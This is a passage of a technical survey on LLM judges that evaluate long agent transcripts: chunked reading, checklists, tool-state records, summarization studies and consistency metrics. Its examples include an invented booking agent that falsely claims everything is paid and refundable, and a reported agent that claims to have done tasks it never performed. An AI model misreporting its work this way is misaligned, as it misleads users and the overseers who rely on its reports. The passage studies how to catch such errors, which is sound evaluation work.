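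A quotation can still be useless without its context. Kim and Koch (2026), in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, built short artificial conversations in which a user either stated a choice or accepted an earlier offer from the assistant. They then cut each conversation down to the user's messages plus the last three messages of any kind. All 64 conversations with a stated choice still contained the necessary information, but none of the 64 with an accepted offer did, because the cut kept the user's acceptance and removed the offer it referred to.

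Restoring the offer raised one model's correct answers on those conversations from 3 to 42, compared with a control prompt of the same length. If the user in the trip example had replied "yes, the second one" to a list of hotels, the note would have to quote the second hotel as well.

### TrajDebug's mixed-detail view

TrajDebug, the fault-finding system by Qi and colleagues, passes no notes from judge to judge. A model first prepares three versions of every step:

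- The high-detail version has up to 3,000 characters and keeps the original instruction, action and result.
- The medium-detail version has up to 1,200 characters and summarises what the agent intended, did and changed.
- The low-detail version has up to 600 characters and records general progress, important names and unfinished commitments.

A judge then examines each step in turn. According to the paper's implementation details, it receives the task instruction, the current step and the two steps before it in high detail, the three before those in medium detail, and all earlier steps in low detail. It may report an error only if it can quote both the agent's mistake and the text that the mistake contradicts.

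Each version comes directly from the original step, so a fact is compressed only once, however long the run is. An error in one summary doesn't spread to the others, and the software can judge steps in parallel once the versions exist.

TrajDebug's prompt is longer as a result. For the closing message at turn 59, the three high-detail steps take up to 9,000 characters, the three medium-detail ones up to 3,600 and the other 53 up to 31,800. The total is at most 44,400 characters, or about 11,000 tokens. At the end of a 287-step software repair, the limit is about 181,000 characters, which is 40% of the average length of the full log. TrajDebug also needs a model call for every step it judges, plus the calls that prepare the versions.

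Qi and colleagues tested the system on 869 failed runs from seven sets of tasks. Averaged across the sets, it found the exact decisive step 34.1% of the time, compared with 25.7% when the same model, Qwen3-235B, read each run in one prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best single-prompt result, at 31.3%.

When they replaced the three versions with simple truncation, average accuracy on two of the sets fell from 38.6% to 17.6%, the largest drop from removing any component. This probably exaggerates the value of the mixed-detail view. The same model scored 30.1% with truncated text and none of TrajDebug's components, so the other components must work badly on truncated text. The test also compares compression only with truncation, so it can't show whether a developer should prefer compression or running notes.

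A judge that reads a transcript in chunks can use this idea without judging every step separately. The judge of turns 52 to 60 could read its own chunk in full, turns 42 to 51 in medium detail and the first 41 turns in low detail. Under TrajDebug's limits, the earlier turns would take up at most 36,600 characters, or about 9,000 tokens. Many turns, such as the 15-character "Created, unpaid", are already shorter than the limit, so the software can copy them instead of summarizing them.

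## Passing a checklist and a record of tool state between chunks

Free-text notes can lose a fact whenever a judge rewrites them. A checklist reduces that risk because every judge gets the same fixed list of criteria and can change only the true or false value beside each one.

The LongCat team at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and booking company, built a judge of this kind for *VitaBench* (2025) and compared its verdicts with human labels.

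### How the evaluator works

The benchmark has 400 tasks in which an agent orders deliveries, books restaurants and arranges travel for a user played by another language model. Runs averaged 61 turns for models that reason before answering and 70 for the others. People wrote the criteria for each task, such as "restaurant within 500m". The team chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge because it was not one of the agents being tested.

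The software divides each run into windows of 10 turns, with two turns shared between neighbours. The prompt for each window contains:

- information about the environment;
- the complete user instruction;
- the window's number and the total number of windows;
- the 10 turns;
- every criterion with its current value.

All values start as false. For each criterion, the judge returns an identifier, a restatement, a short explanation and the updated value, and the software gives the updated values to the judge of the next window. If the values after the last window are s₁ to s_k, each 0 or 1, then

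score = 1 if s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k = k, and 0 otherwise

so a single unmet criterion fails the run.

The complete instruction gives this judge an advantage it wouldn't have on real conversations. The instruction lists every requirement from the start, but the simulated user reveals them gradually, so the judge of the first window sees requirements that the agent receives only later. A pinned header for a real conversation can contain only what the user wrote.

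The prompt also includes warnings about mistakes the judge is likely to make. The judge should not credit the agent with recommending something that appears only in a tool result, because the user can't see tool results. It should also watch for the agent's own errors, since an agent may treat a failed order as placed. Quantities and delivery times have to match exactly, but an address only has to serve the same purpose.

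In the invented trip, one criterion might be "hotel booked and paid for". The judge of window 17–26 sees "created, unpaid" and leaves the value at false. No later window contains a payment, so the value is still false after turn 60 and the run fails. Because the value starts as false, no judge has to notice or record the missing payment.

The value carries very little information, though, because it would also be false if the agent had never tried to book a hotel. If the agent had paid at turn 50 using only an order number, the judge of that window might not know which order the payment was for, and could wrongly leave the criterion at false.

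### Permanent and reversible marks

*VitaBench* describes two different rules for changing a criterion's value. According to the main text, once the agent satisfies a criterion in any window, the evaluator permanently marks it as satisfied. The prompt in the appendix lets the judge change true back to false, but only if the agent's actions in the current window overturned an earlier correct result. The judge works from the prompt, so its marks were probably reversible in practice, unless the software prevented the change.

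Suppose the checklist for the trip includes "refundable train seat reserved". The agent reserves the seat at turn 33, so the judge of window 25–34 changes the value to true. At turn 44 the agent cancels the seat. If marks are reversible, the judge of window 41–50 can change the value back to false. Otherwise it stays true, and the run gets credit for a reservation that no longer exists.

The reason for the cancellation also matters. If the user asked for it, the agent did everything right. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the user plans to order two bitter-melon teas, remembers that a friend doesn't eat bitter melon, and wants the order cancelled and replaced. A later wording of the prompt, in both *MAS-Gate* (2026) and *MAS-Loop* (2026), tells the judge not to overturn the original mark when the user's own needs changed, for example when the user cancels after placing an order.

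*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate desktop applications, uses a stricter rule. Its judge examines one criterion at a time and must report failure if a later step undid the work that met it. The table shows the final value for the train seat under each rule.

| Rule | The agent cancelled by mistake | The user asked for the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent marks | True | True |
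| Original prompt | False | Unclear |
| Later prompt | False | True |
| Failure if a later step undid it | False | False, if the judge reads the rule literally |

The later prompt is the best of these for deciding whether the agent served the user well, but it doesn't describe the situation at the end of the run. If the agent cancels the train at the user's request, the checklist value is still true even though the user no longer has a seat. A judge using the checklist to check the closing message, "everything is booked", could wrongly count the train as booked.

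A prohibition such as "refundable bookings only" needs another rule because the agent must obey it throughout the run. If the criterion starts as false like every other, a judge may change it to true when the agent reserves the refundable train seat at turn 33. If that mark were permanent, it would hide the non-refundable purchase at turn 47. Under the original prompt, the judge of window 41–50 could change the value to false, but a later refundable purchase might lead another judge to change it back to true.

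A checklist item for a prohibition is safer if it starts as true, changes to false at the first violation, and stays false. A developer who wants to forgive violations that the agent repairs can add a separate value for them.

Permanent marks also preserve the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks an unmet criterion as true in 2% of windows, and these mistakes are independent, the criterion has a 15% chance of being marked true by the end of eight windows. Reversible marks would not help much, because the prompt allows a reversal only when the agent undoes something, and a later judge usually has no evidence that an earlier one was wrong.

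Developers can avoid choosing a rule in advance by storing changes instead of values. Each judge would report events such as "train seat reserved, turn 33" and "train seat cancelled at the user's request, turn 44". Software would remove duplicates from shared turns, put the events in order and apply whichever rule suits the question. The judges could also work in parallel, because none would need the previous judge's values.

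### Agreement with human labels

The LongCat team tested the evaluator by removing parts of it and comparing the verdicts with human labels. The runs came from GLM-4.5 working on cross-scenario tasks, which combine deliveries, restaurants and travel. Task accuracy is the share of runs on which the judge agreed with the human label, and criterion accuracy is the share of individual criteria on which it did.

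| What the judge used | Runs passed | Task accuracy | Criterion accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows and checklist | 20% | 95% | 88.5% | 0.828 |
| Full transcript and checklist | 19% | 90% | 87.6% | 0.604 |
| Windows and an external memory, no checklist | 91% | 22% | Not reported | 0.018 |
| Full transcript, no checklist | 82% | 32% | Not reported | 0.067 |

Cohen's kappa, which Ravi and colleagues also used, corrects for chance agreement:

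κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters because most of these runs failed. The first row's figures imply that people passed about 15% of the runs and the judge passed 20%. Two raters passing runs at random at those rates would both pass a run 3% of the time and both fail it 68% of the time, so chance agreement is 71%. The observed agreement of 95% gives a kappa of 0.24/0.29, or 0.83. A judge that failed every run without reading it would have a kappa of zero but would still be right about 85% of the time, only about five points below the 90% accuracy with the full transcript.

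*VitaBench* does not give the number of runs in this test. All eight percentages for runs passed and task accuracy are whole numbers, which suggests 100 runs, one for each cross-scenario task. This is only an estimate, because the rows don't quite fit a single set of 100 labels. For example, if people marked 15% of the runs as passed, the kappa in the second row should be about 0.65 instead of 0.604.

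With 100 runs, the advantage of windows over the full transcript would be five verdicts. Even if the two methods disagreed on only those five runs, equally accurate methods would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. That is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and any further disagreements would weaken the result. The difference in criterion accuracy was less than one percentage point. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that windows help.

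The first row also shows the direction of the judge's mistakes. If people passed 15 of 100 runs, the judge passed 20, and the two disagreed on five, then all five mistakes were runs that the judge passed and people failed. Marks that are easy to set and hard to remove would produce this pattern, but so could other causes.

Task accuracy (95%) is higher than criterion accuracy (88.5%) because the score is all-or-nothing. A run that misses three criteria still gets the right verdict if the judge catches only one of them. If errors were independent, all the values on a 10-item list would be right only 29% of the time, so a developer who uses them to show customers which requirements an agent missed can expect some wrong entries.

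The checklist made a far bigger difference, but the experiment doesn't show why, because removing it took away both the criteria and the values passed between windows. Without criteria, the judge passed 91% of the runs, probably because it had only a general sense of whether the agent had done its job. The team could have isolated the effect of passing values by giving every judge the criteria without the earlier values, then combining their answers in software.

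Without a checklist, the judge was less accurate with windows than with the full transcript, even though an external memory was meant to supply the earlier context. The paper does not describe what this memory stored, so the result may not apply to well-designed notes.

The experiment leaves several other parts of the design untested:

- The team did not vary overlap alone. Every windowed test used 10 turns with two shared, and the full-transcript tests removed the windows and the overlap together.
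- The printed prompt always includes the complete user instruction, so the results don't show how much a judge would lose without it.
- The team reports results for one judge and for one agent's runs. A newer judge might read the full transcript more accurately, since VitaBench runs are fairly short.

The test also may not have required much long-term memory. In a 66-turn example from the paper, the agent reserves a restaurant table, orders a delivery and books a train. Each tool first returns "unpaid", and the payment succeeds two turns later. If each numbered message counts as a turn, windows of 10 turns with an overlap of two contain each order and its payment together. A checklist that works on such runs could still fail on the trip, where 38 turns separate the unpaid hotel from the claim that the agent paid for it.

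### Later versions

In January 2026 the LongCat team updated *VitaBench* with corrected data and tools, and newer judge models. According to the repository, the best agent now completes 32.5% of the cross-scenario tasks, compared with 30% in the original paper. The repository's introduction gives no new figures for agreement between the judge and people.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to users whose preferences change over a series of tasks. It also switched the judge to GPT-4.1 and began applying the criteria to the agent's final action as well as to the whole run. A separate check on the outcome could catch a criterion that a judge marked as true too early. The main text does not repeat the test against human labels, and there appears to be no independent replication. The kappa of 0.828 therefore applies to the 2025 judge, and a developer who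 uses a newer version should measure agreement again.

### A record of tool state

A checklist tracks whether the agent met the requirements, while a tool-state record tracks what currently exists. It has a row for every object that a tool created or changed, with the object's identifier, its status and the turn that last changed it. In the trip, the judge of turns 57 to 60 would receive this record, with invented identifiers:

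| Object | Identifier | Status | Last changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | H1 | Created, unpaid | Turn 21 |
| Train seat | T1 | Cancelled | Turn 44 |
| Fare | F1 | Bought, non-refundable | Turn 47 |

The first row contradicts the claim at turn 59 that everything is paid, and the third row contradicts the claim that everything is refundable. The claim that everything is booked holds for the hotel and the fare, and the second row shows that the judge should not count the train. The judge can reach all three conclusions without seeing any turn before 57.

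Code can fill in most of the record, because many tools return structured data. In the example run in *VitaBench*, the restaurant tool returns a booking number, the time, the number of guests, the price and the status "unpaid". The payment tool returns only "Payment successful", so the code has to take the booking number from the payment call. A general procedure would be:

1. Match each tool result to its call.
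2. Take the object's identifier from the result, or from the call if the result has none.
3. If the result includes a status, copy it into the object's row with the turn number. Otherwise, apply a rule for that tool, such as changing "unpaid" to "paid" after a successful payment.
4. If the call failed, leave the row as it is.
5. If the code can't interpret the result, set the status to "unknown" and give the judge the original text.

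The developer needs rules only for tools that change something, which are 27 of the 66 tools in VitaBench's full set. VitaBench's tool descriptions also state the expected outcome of each call, which would make the rules easier to write.

The code reads every tool result, so as long as it recognizes every payment tool, an entry still marked "unpaid" means that no payment has arrived, and judges don't have to renew a note about it. If the code misses a payment tool, a paid hotel will still appear as unpaid, so the record should end with a list of calls that the code could not interpret.

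The code can also build the full record before any judge starts. Each judge then receives the record as it stood just before the first turn of its chunk, so all the judges can run in parallel.

The last column helps reveal outdated results. If a coding agent's tests passed at turn 25 and the agent edited the file at turn 30, the latest test result is still "passed", but it doesn't support a claim that the current version passes its tests.

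### How much detail the record needs

One status per order is sometimes too coarse. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), which checks the saved data after agents act, describes an order with a delivered phone and an unshipped phone case. The customer wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled. The agent should cancel the case, leave the phone alone, refund 35 to the original payment methods and set the order to partially cancelled. When the experimenters changed the refund to 36, a comparison of the values rejected the result. A record that listed only "order: partially cancelled" would have missed the error. Each item the agent can change separately should have its own row, with any amounts the criteria mention.

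The record can also expose forbidden actions if the developer lists the statuses in which each action is allowed. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) includes the rules for an online shop in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An order can be pending, processed, delivered or cancelled, and an agent may cancel only a pending one. Code can therefore flag a change from "delivered" to "cancelled" without using a judge. Under the same rules, a refund to a gift card is immediate, but other refunds take five to seven business days. The customer may still be waiting for the money after an order is cancelled, so the refund should have its own status.

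The text that a tool returns can be wrong. In a test from *LiveUIBench* (2026), a user asked an application to change a sensor's priority to medium. The interface acknowledged the update and showed "Normal" as the selected label, but independent checks found that the saved priority was low. A record based on the acknowledgement would have repeated the error. The record should note when an agent or a test program reads an object back after changing it, because a status read from storage is stronger evidence than a success message. In the 66-turn VitaBench run, the agent looked up the train order after paying and received the status "paid", but it never checked the restaurant or delivery order this way.

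A run with hundreds of tool calls can produce a long record. *π-Bench* (2026), which tests personal assistants, stores the name, input and result of every tool call, but shows the judge only the calls relevant to the criterion being judged. It argues that this makes judgments more reliable and easier to audit. A judge reading one chunk could similarly receive only the rows of the record that its chunk or criteria mention. The judge of the closing message should receive every row, since a claim like "everything is booked" refers to all of them.

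### Lessons from dialogue state tracking

Designers of booking and customer-service systems have long faced a similar problem, which they address with dialogue state tracking. The tracker records what a user wants as slots and values, such as "hotel area: centre" or "train day: Friday". After each message, it keeps each slot's value unless the message warrants replacing or deleting it.

The same default suits a tool-state record. A judge or program should update only the rows that the new turns affect and leave the others unchanged, as with append-only notes.

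The common errors in dialogue state tracking would also affect a record that a model fills in:

- An early error carries forward, because the tracker builds each new state on the last one.
- Trackers tend to miss deletions, which are much rarer than additions. In the trip, a model might record the train reservation but miss its cancellation.
- A tracker can treat an offer as a choice. If the agent lists three hotels and the user asks about one, the record may show that hotel as booked.
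- A value can end up in the wrong slot, such as a hotel's refund condition in the row for the fare.

Code that reads structured results avoids most of these errors, and identifiers prevent many mix-ups between objects. A model still has to interpret free-text tool results and whatever the user says about a booking.

Researchers often score dialogue state trackers by joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot is correct. A tool-state record needs a similarly strict measure, because the final judge may rely on a single row that is wrong.

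Chen and colleagues recently tested records that models maintain themselves. Their agents had to follow users' preferences as these appeared, changed and disappeared, using either the full history or only a memory that they updated before each task. The five models that did best with the full history all did worse with the memory. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, dropped from an average score of 50.3% to 45.4%. Some weaker models improved, including o4-mini, which rose from 21% to 27%. Preferences are vaguer than booking statuses, so these results probably overstate the losses for tool state. They still suggest that a strong judge has less to gain than a weaker one from a record written by a model, and that the original text should stay available.

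Some preference changes in that benchmark happen without any message, such as when a user recovers from an illness and stops wanting light meals. Tool state can change silently too, for example if a hotel releases an unpaid room between turns 21 and 59. The record therefore contains only the last known status, and a judge should not treat an old "created" as proof that the room is still held.

### Faults that nobody listed

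A checklist can't record a fault that matches none of its criteria. If the list for the trip covers the hotel, the fare and the refund condition but not the accuracy of the agent's messages, the agent's false claims at turn 59 don't change any value. The run would fail anyway because of the hotel and the fare. But if the agent had paid for the hotel and bought a refundable fare, then falsely told the user that breakfast was included, the run would meet every criterion and pass.

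The 66-turn example in *VitaBench* contains two faults that a checklist covering only the restaurant, the delivery and the train ticket would miss. The user asks for a table near the accessible pathway, and the agent books a table without passing on the request, then tells the user it noted the preference. Later it promises six reminders, from a departure alert at 05:15 to a taxi alert at 14:10, without calling any tool to schedule them. The paper doesn't print the criteria for this task.

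A tool-state record helps here because the code adds a row for every object, whether or not anyone expected it. If the agent booked two hotels by accident, the record would contain two open bookings, while the criterion "hotel booked" would still be true. The record also helps when an object is missing, since a judge that reads about six reminders but finds none in the record has good reason to doubt that they were created.

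The record can't replace the checklist, though. The LongCat team points out that recommendations and plans may leave no trace in a database. If an agent recommends a restaurant with no wheelchair access and the user books it outside the system, the record stays empty.

A checklist also doesn't show who caused a failure. The team examined 76 criteria that Claude Opus 4.1 had failed and attributed 9.2% of them to mistakes by the simulated user. The analysis started from failed criteria, so it could not include faults that no criterion covered.

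Developers can add an open field where each judge reports faults that aren't on the checklist, with a turn number and a quotation. The software should append these reports without changing the score, because an open question tends to produce false alarms. A final judge can then check the reports against the original turns. If the same fault appears in several runs, the developer can add it to the checklist and judge the earlier runs again.

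## What long-document summarization has measured

Researchers who summarize books have faced the same problem as developers of chunked judges and have measured it more extensively. Some of their studies compare ways of combining what a model reads in separate chunks. Others test how well a model checks whether a long text supports a claim, which is closer to judging.

### Merging and updating

There are two standard ways to summarize a text that is too long for the model. In hierarchical merging, the model summarizes each chunk separately, then merges neighbouring summaries into ones that cover more of the text, and repeats the merging until one summary remains. In incremental updating, the model keeps a single summary, revises it after each chunk, and compresses it when it grows too long.

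When a judge reports on each chunk separately and a model then combines the reports, the process is a form of merging. STITCH's running notes are a form of updating.

Updating puts early facts at more risk than late ones because the model rewrites them more often. With six chunks, the model writes the trip's refund condition once and then revises it five times, but it revises the fare bought in the fifth chunk only once. Merging puts early and late facts at almost the same risk. Merging in pairs reduces six summaries to three, then two, then one, so the model writes any fact at most four times.

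Merging n summaries in pairs takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, while updating a running summary takes n − 1 revisions, so the gap widens with length. For 93 chunks, that is seven rounds or 92 revisions. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), which merges passages found by a search system, uses parallel merging partly to limit the number of rounds, since every merge can lose or invent information.

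Updating has its own advantage because the model reads each later chunk with a summary of what came before. If that summary includes "refundable bookings only", it shows that the non-refundable fare at turn 47 is worth recording. A model that summarizes turns 42 to 51 alone may write only "bought a fare", and a later merge can't recover the missing detail. A pinned header would give a merging judge the same advantage.

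### BooookScore

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 100 books averaging 190,000 tokens. All the books were less than a year old, so the models were unlikely to have seen summaries of them in training. GPT-4, which could then read about 8,000 tokens at once, summarized each book with both methods, in chunks of 4,096 tokens.

Four annotators read the summaries without the books and marked every passage that confused them. They marked 840 passages in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. When they checked each other's marks, they agreed with 79.7% of them. The table shows the number of errors per 100 sentences.

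| Error | Updating | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail about a person, object or place | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Missing detail about an event | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Missing reason or motive | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Repetition | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Detail that doesn't matter to the plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Contradiction | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Grammar or ambiguous wording | 0.82 | 0.71 |

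Omissions, in the first three rows, make up more than half of the errors under both methods.

Chang and colleagues then automated the annotation. Their metric, also called BooookScore, is the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 finds none of these errors. The annotators agreed with 78.2% of its marks, about as often as with each other's. The metric allowed a comparison of more models and chunk sizes:

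| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

With the smaller chunks, every model produced more coherent summaries by merging than by updating. Larger chunks did not improve the merged summaries, but they raised Claude 2's score for updating by 12 points. A book of average length splits into 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens or three of 88,000, so with the larger chunks the model revises its summary twice instead of 92 times. This suggests that a judge that keeps running notes should read the largest chunks it can handle well.

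The annotators who compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries preferred the updated one for detail 83% of the time and the merged one 11%. They preferred the merged one for structure (59% to 35%) and, narrowly, overall (54% to 44%). Detail matters more than structure for judging, so these preferences are a weak reason to choose merging.

BooookScore also doesn't measure whether a summary is true to the book. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, Claude 2 scored above 90 under both methods, but Chang and colleagues observed that its summaries left out key events from the beginning or middle and concentrated on the end. Its summary of one family saga omitted the entire story of the first generation.

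### Adding source text to the merge

Later work has tried to make merged summaries more accurate by giving the model some of the original text at every merge. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 on 151 sets of US court documents and 194 recent novels, all longer than 100,000 tokens and split into 8,000-token chunks.

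Passages were selected in three ways: by a program trained to extract important sentences, by a search that used the chunk's summary as the query, and by the model itself, which was asked to cite passages as it wrote. The model then received the passages either in place of the summaries or alongside them as support.

The table shows some results for the 70-billion-parameter model on the novels. PRISMA compares the facts in a summary with those in an expert's summary, and AlignScore compares the summary with the novel itself. The last column comes from a manual check of summaries of one novel.

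| Method | PRISMA | AlignScore | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading, cut to fit | 35.2 | 57.9 | 60.0% |
| Merging summaries | 42.2 | 57.8 | 59.1% |
| Merging summaries, with extracted sentences as support | 45.6 | 58.5 | 72.7% |
| Merging extracted sentences only | 23.5 | 59.7 | 48.8% |

Extracted sentences helped when they supported the intermediate summaries but not when they replaced them. Ou and Lapata found that summaries built only from original passages often dwelt on casual dialogue and scene descriptions, because each passage described one event at length and left less room for others. The replacement method still scored highest of the four methods on AlignScore, which measures only whether the source supports each sentence and so can't detect that a summary has the wrong contents.

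The manual check is much too small to establish whether adding support helps. The percentages for plain merging and for merging with support are both consistent with 22 claims per summary, which would make the difference between them three claims. But PRISMA scores were also better when extracts were added as support, on both datasets and with both sizes of model.

This supports giving a judge the original turns along with the notes that cite them. The software should fetch those turns from the full transcript. In Ou and Lapata's method, each merge selects only from passages that the previous one kept, so later merges cannot recover a passage missed in the first round.

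Many current models can read a 190,000-token book in one pass, but the studies covered here provide little evidence of how faithful the resulting summaries are. Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000 tokens, so Ou and Lapata had to cut off the end of longer texts when they tested it in one pass. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) measured faithfulness at different source lengths and found 83.3% at 1,000 tokens and 86.8% at 8,000, with no steady trend in between. Those sources are far shorter than a book or a transcript of a software repair.

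Checking the summary of one book by hand costs $200 to $250 and takes 10 hours, not counting the time to read the book, according to figures Ou and Lapata cite. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports doubts about whether human evaluations of such summaries are reproducible, partly because a long text has many valid summaries.

### Checking claims against a long source

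Automatic checkers are more like a judge. A factual-consistency metric estimates how well a source supports its summary. Many such metrics use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Older metrics could read only short texts. According to *LongDocFACTScore* (2023), they cut off more than half of a long source on average.

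Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, split both texts instead. The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Have an NLI model estimate the probability that each source sentence implies each summary sentence.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest of these probabilities.
4. Average the results.

If E_ij is the probability that source sentence i implies summary sentence j, a summary of n sentences gets

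score = (1/n) × Σ_j max_i E_ij

In the paper's example, the best matches for three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average to a score of 0.67. The third summary sentence is false, but when the same NLI model processed the whole article and summary together, it gave a 91% probability that the article implied the summary.

The effect of splitting depended on the model. The table shows how accurately the method detected inconsistent summaries of news articles when it compared each summary sentence with pieces of the article of different sizes. The figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones. Guessing scores 50%.

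| Piece of the source | NLI model trained on one dataset | NLI model trained on two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Paragraph | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Two sentences | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| One sentence | 70.3 | 72.1 |

Using small pieces raised the first model's accuracy by more than 12 points but made almost no difference to the second's. The effect of long text varies just as much between judges.

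Later metrics use larger chunks but still score each summary sentence by its best match. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, finds the best chunk for each summary sentence and averages the scores. *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (Lattimer, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents SCALE, which uses chunks as large as the computer's memory allows. SCALE prompts a language model to judge whether each chunk implies the sentence and takes the highest probability of "yes".

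### When the support is in several places

Lattimer and colleagues chose large chunks because a claim may need several source sentences together to support it. A metric that scores each source sentence separately gives such a claim a low score even when it is true, because no single sentence fully supports it. They collected summaries of 52 television scripts, which averaged about 6,000 tokens each, and asked annotators to mark the script lines that supported each accurate summary sentence. Each of these sentences had five supporting lines on average.

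In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) varied the amount of surrounding text. For each summary sentence, their software found the most similar source sentences, added w neighbours on each side, and kept the highest score. The table shows average scores for three of the six metrics they tested.

| Metric | Legal judgments, w = 0 | Legal judgments, w = 2 | Science fiction, w = 0 | Science fiction, w = 2 |
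|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| MiniCheck | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| SummaC, simple version | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Adding four sentences of context raised AlignScore's scores on the legal texts by more than three quarters. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels, so the higher scores don't prove higher accuracy. But experts wrote the science-fiction summaries, so a score of 0.10 probably means that the metric missed support that was in the source text.

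Mujahid and colleagues also examined broad claims, which resemble many parts of the source and whose evidence is probably more scattered. Most metrics scored these claims lower on the legal and science-fiction texts, but many scored them higher on sets of scientific papers, perhaps because several papers repeated the same statement.

HallDetect, described in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), splits the source five ways, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, and checks each claim against the resulting 31 chunks. The large chunks are meant for finding support that spans several sentences, and the small ones for finding contradictions in a single sentence.

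In the invented trip transcript, the 16-way split would produce chunks of about four turns, and the two-way split would cut after turn 30. The user's request at turn 2 and the purchase at turn 47 would appear together only in the undivided transcript. To connect turns this far apart, HallDetect still depends on a model that can read the whole transcript at once.

Lattimer and colleagues also describe a quick way to find the source of a claim. Their software splits the text in half, keeps the half with the higher score, and repeats until one sentence is left. Because the search returns only one sentence, it could find the request or the purchase but not both. The same limitation may partly explain Zhang and colleagues' poor results from repeatedly halving agent logs.

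Taking the best match also causes a problem for claims that something is true of every item. At turn 59, the agent claims that all the bookings are refundable. The refundable train seat at turn 33 looks like support, so the chunk containing it gives the claim a high score, and the non-refundable fare in another chunk can't lower that score. A reservation also counts as support even if the agent later cancels it.

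A judge should collect the strongest evidence against a claim as well as for it, with turn numbers to show which came later. When Laban and colleagues added the probability of contradiction to their more advanced method, accuracy changed by no more than one point with any of three NLI models. But evidence against a claim could matter more in transcripts, because tool calls often reverse earlier ones, which rarely happens with events in a short news article.

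### Three sources of error

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a formal account of when splitting helps. In their system, models process the chunks separately and another model merges the results. They compare the system's score with the score of a correct answer, and write the ratio as a product:

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_merge × ρ_model

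- ρ_task is the best score that any merging model could reach from perfect chunk reports, divided by the score of a correct answer. It falls when the reports can't hold what the answer requires.
- ρ_merge is the score that the actual merging model reaches from perfect reports, divided by that best score.
- ρ_model is the score from the actual reports, divided by the score from perfect ones. It falls when a model misreads its chunk, which is more likely when the chunk is long.

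If the three values are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system keeps 68% of the ideal score. Taking −log of each ratio turns the product into a sum of losses. In the trip, each kind of loss could produce the same wrong verdict:

| Loss | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Each judge returns only "pass" or "fail", so nothing connects the request at turn 2 with the fare at turn 47. | A pinned header, or reports that list constraints and purchases |
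| Merging | The reports mention an unpaid hotel and the claim that everything is paid, but the final judge overlooks the conflict. | Clearer instructions or a better final judge |
| Model | A judge reads "created, unpaid" and reports a completed booking. | Shorter chunks or a better chunk judge |

Changing the required report format can repair the first loss, but using a better model can't, because even the perfect reports in the definition have to follow that format. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one chunk contains 3, 5 and 9, and another contains 4, 8 and 10. If each model reports the second-smallest number in its chunk, the merging model receives 5 and 8, but the answer is 4. If each reports its two smallest numbers, the merging model receives the answer among them. A chunk judge should likewise report the evidence that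 the final judge needs, even when its own chunk deserves a pass.

They tested the account on texts of 128,000 tokens. The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0 to 1. The measures differ between tasks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Single reading | 1,000-token chunks | Best chunk size | 64,000-token chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value stored under a key | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 (16,000 and 32,000) | 0.91 |
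| Find the kth largest or smallest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 (16,000) | 0.39 |
| Answer open questions | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 (16,000) | 0.41 |
| Summarize | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 (8,000) | 0.21 |
| Name a hidden speaker in a script | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 (64,000) | 0.17 |

Splitting helped most when the answer was in one place or the model could compute it from short reports. On the list of numbers, Llama reading in chunks also did much better than GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 in a single reading. Splitting did not help identify the hidden speaker, because the clues are in conversations throughout the script. Medium-sized chunks worked best for open questions and summaries, which fits a trade-off between misreading long chunks and losing links between short ones.

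The account doesn't explain every result. On open questions, two chunks of 64,000 tokens scored well below a single reading of the whole text, so merging must have lowered the score more than reading shorter chunks raised it. Xu and colleagues can't measure the three losses separately, so they infer them from how scores change with chunk size.

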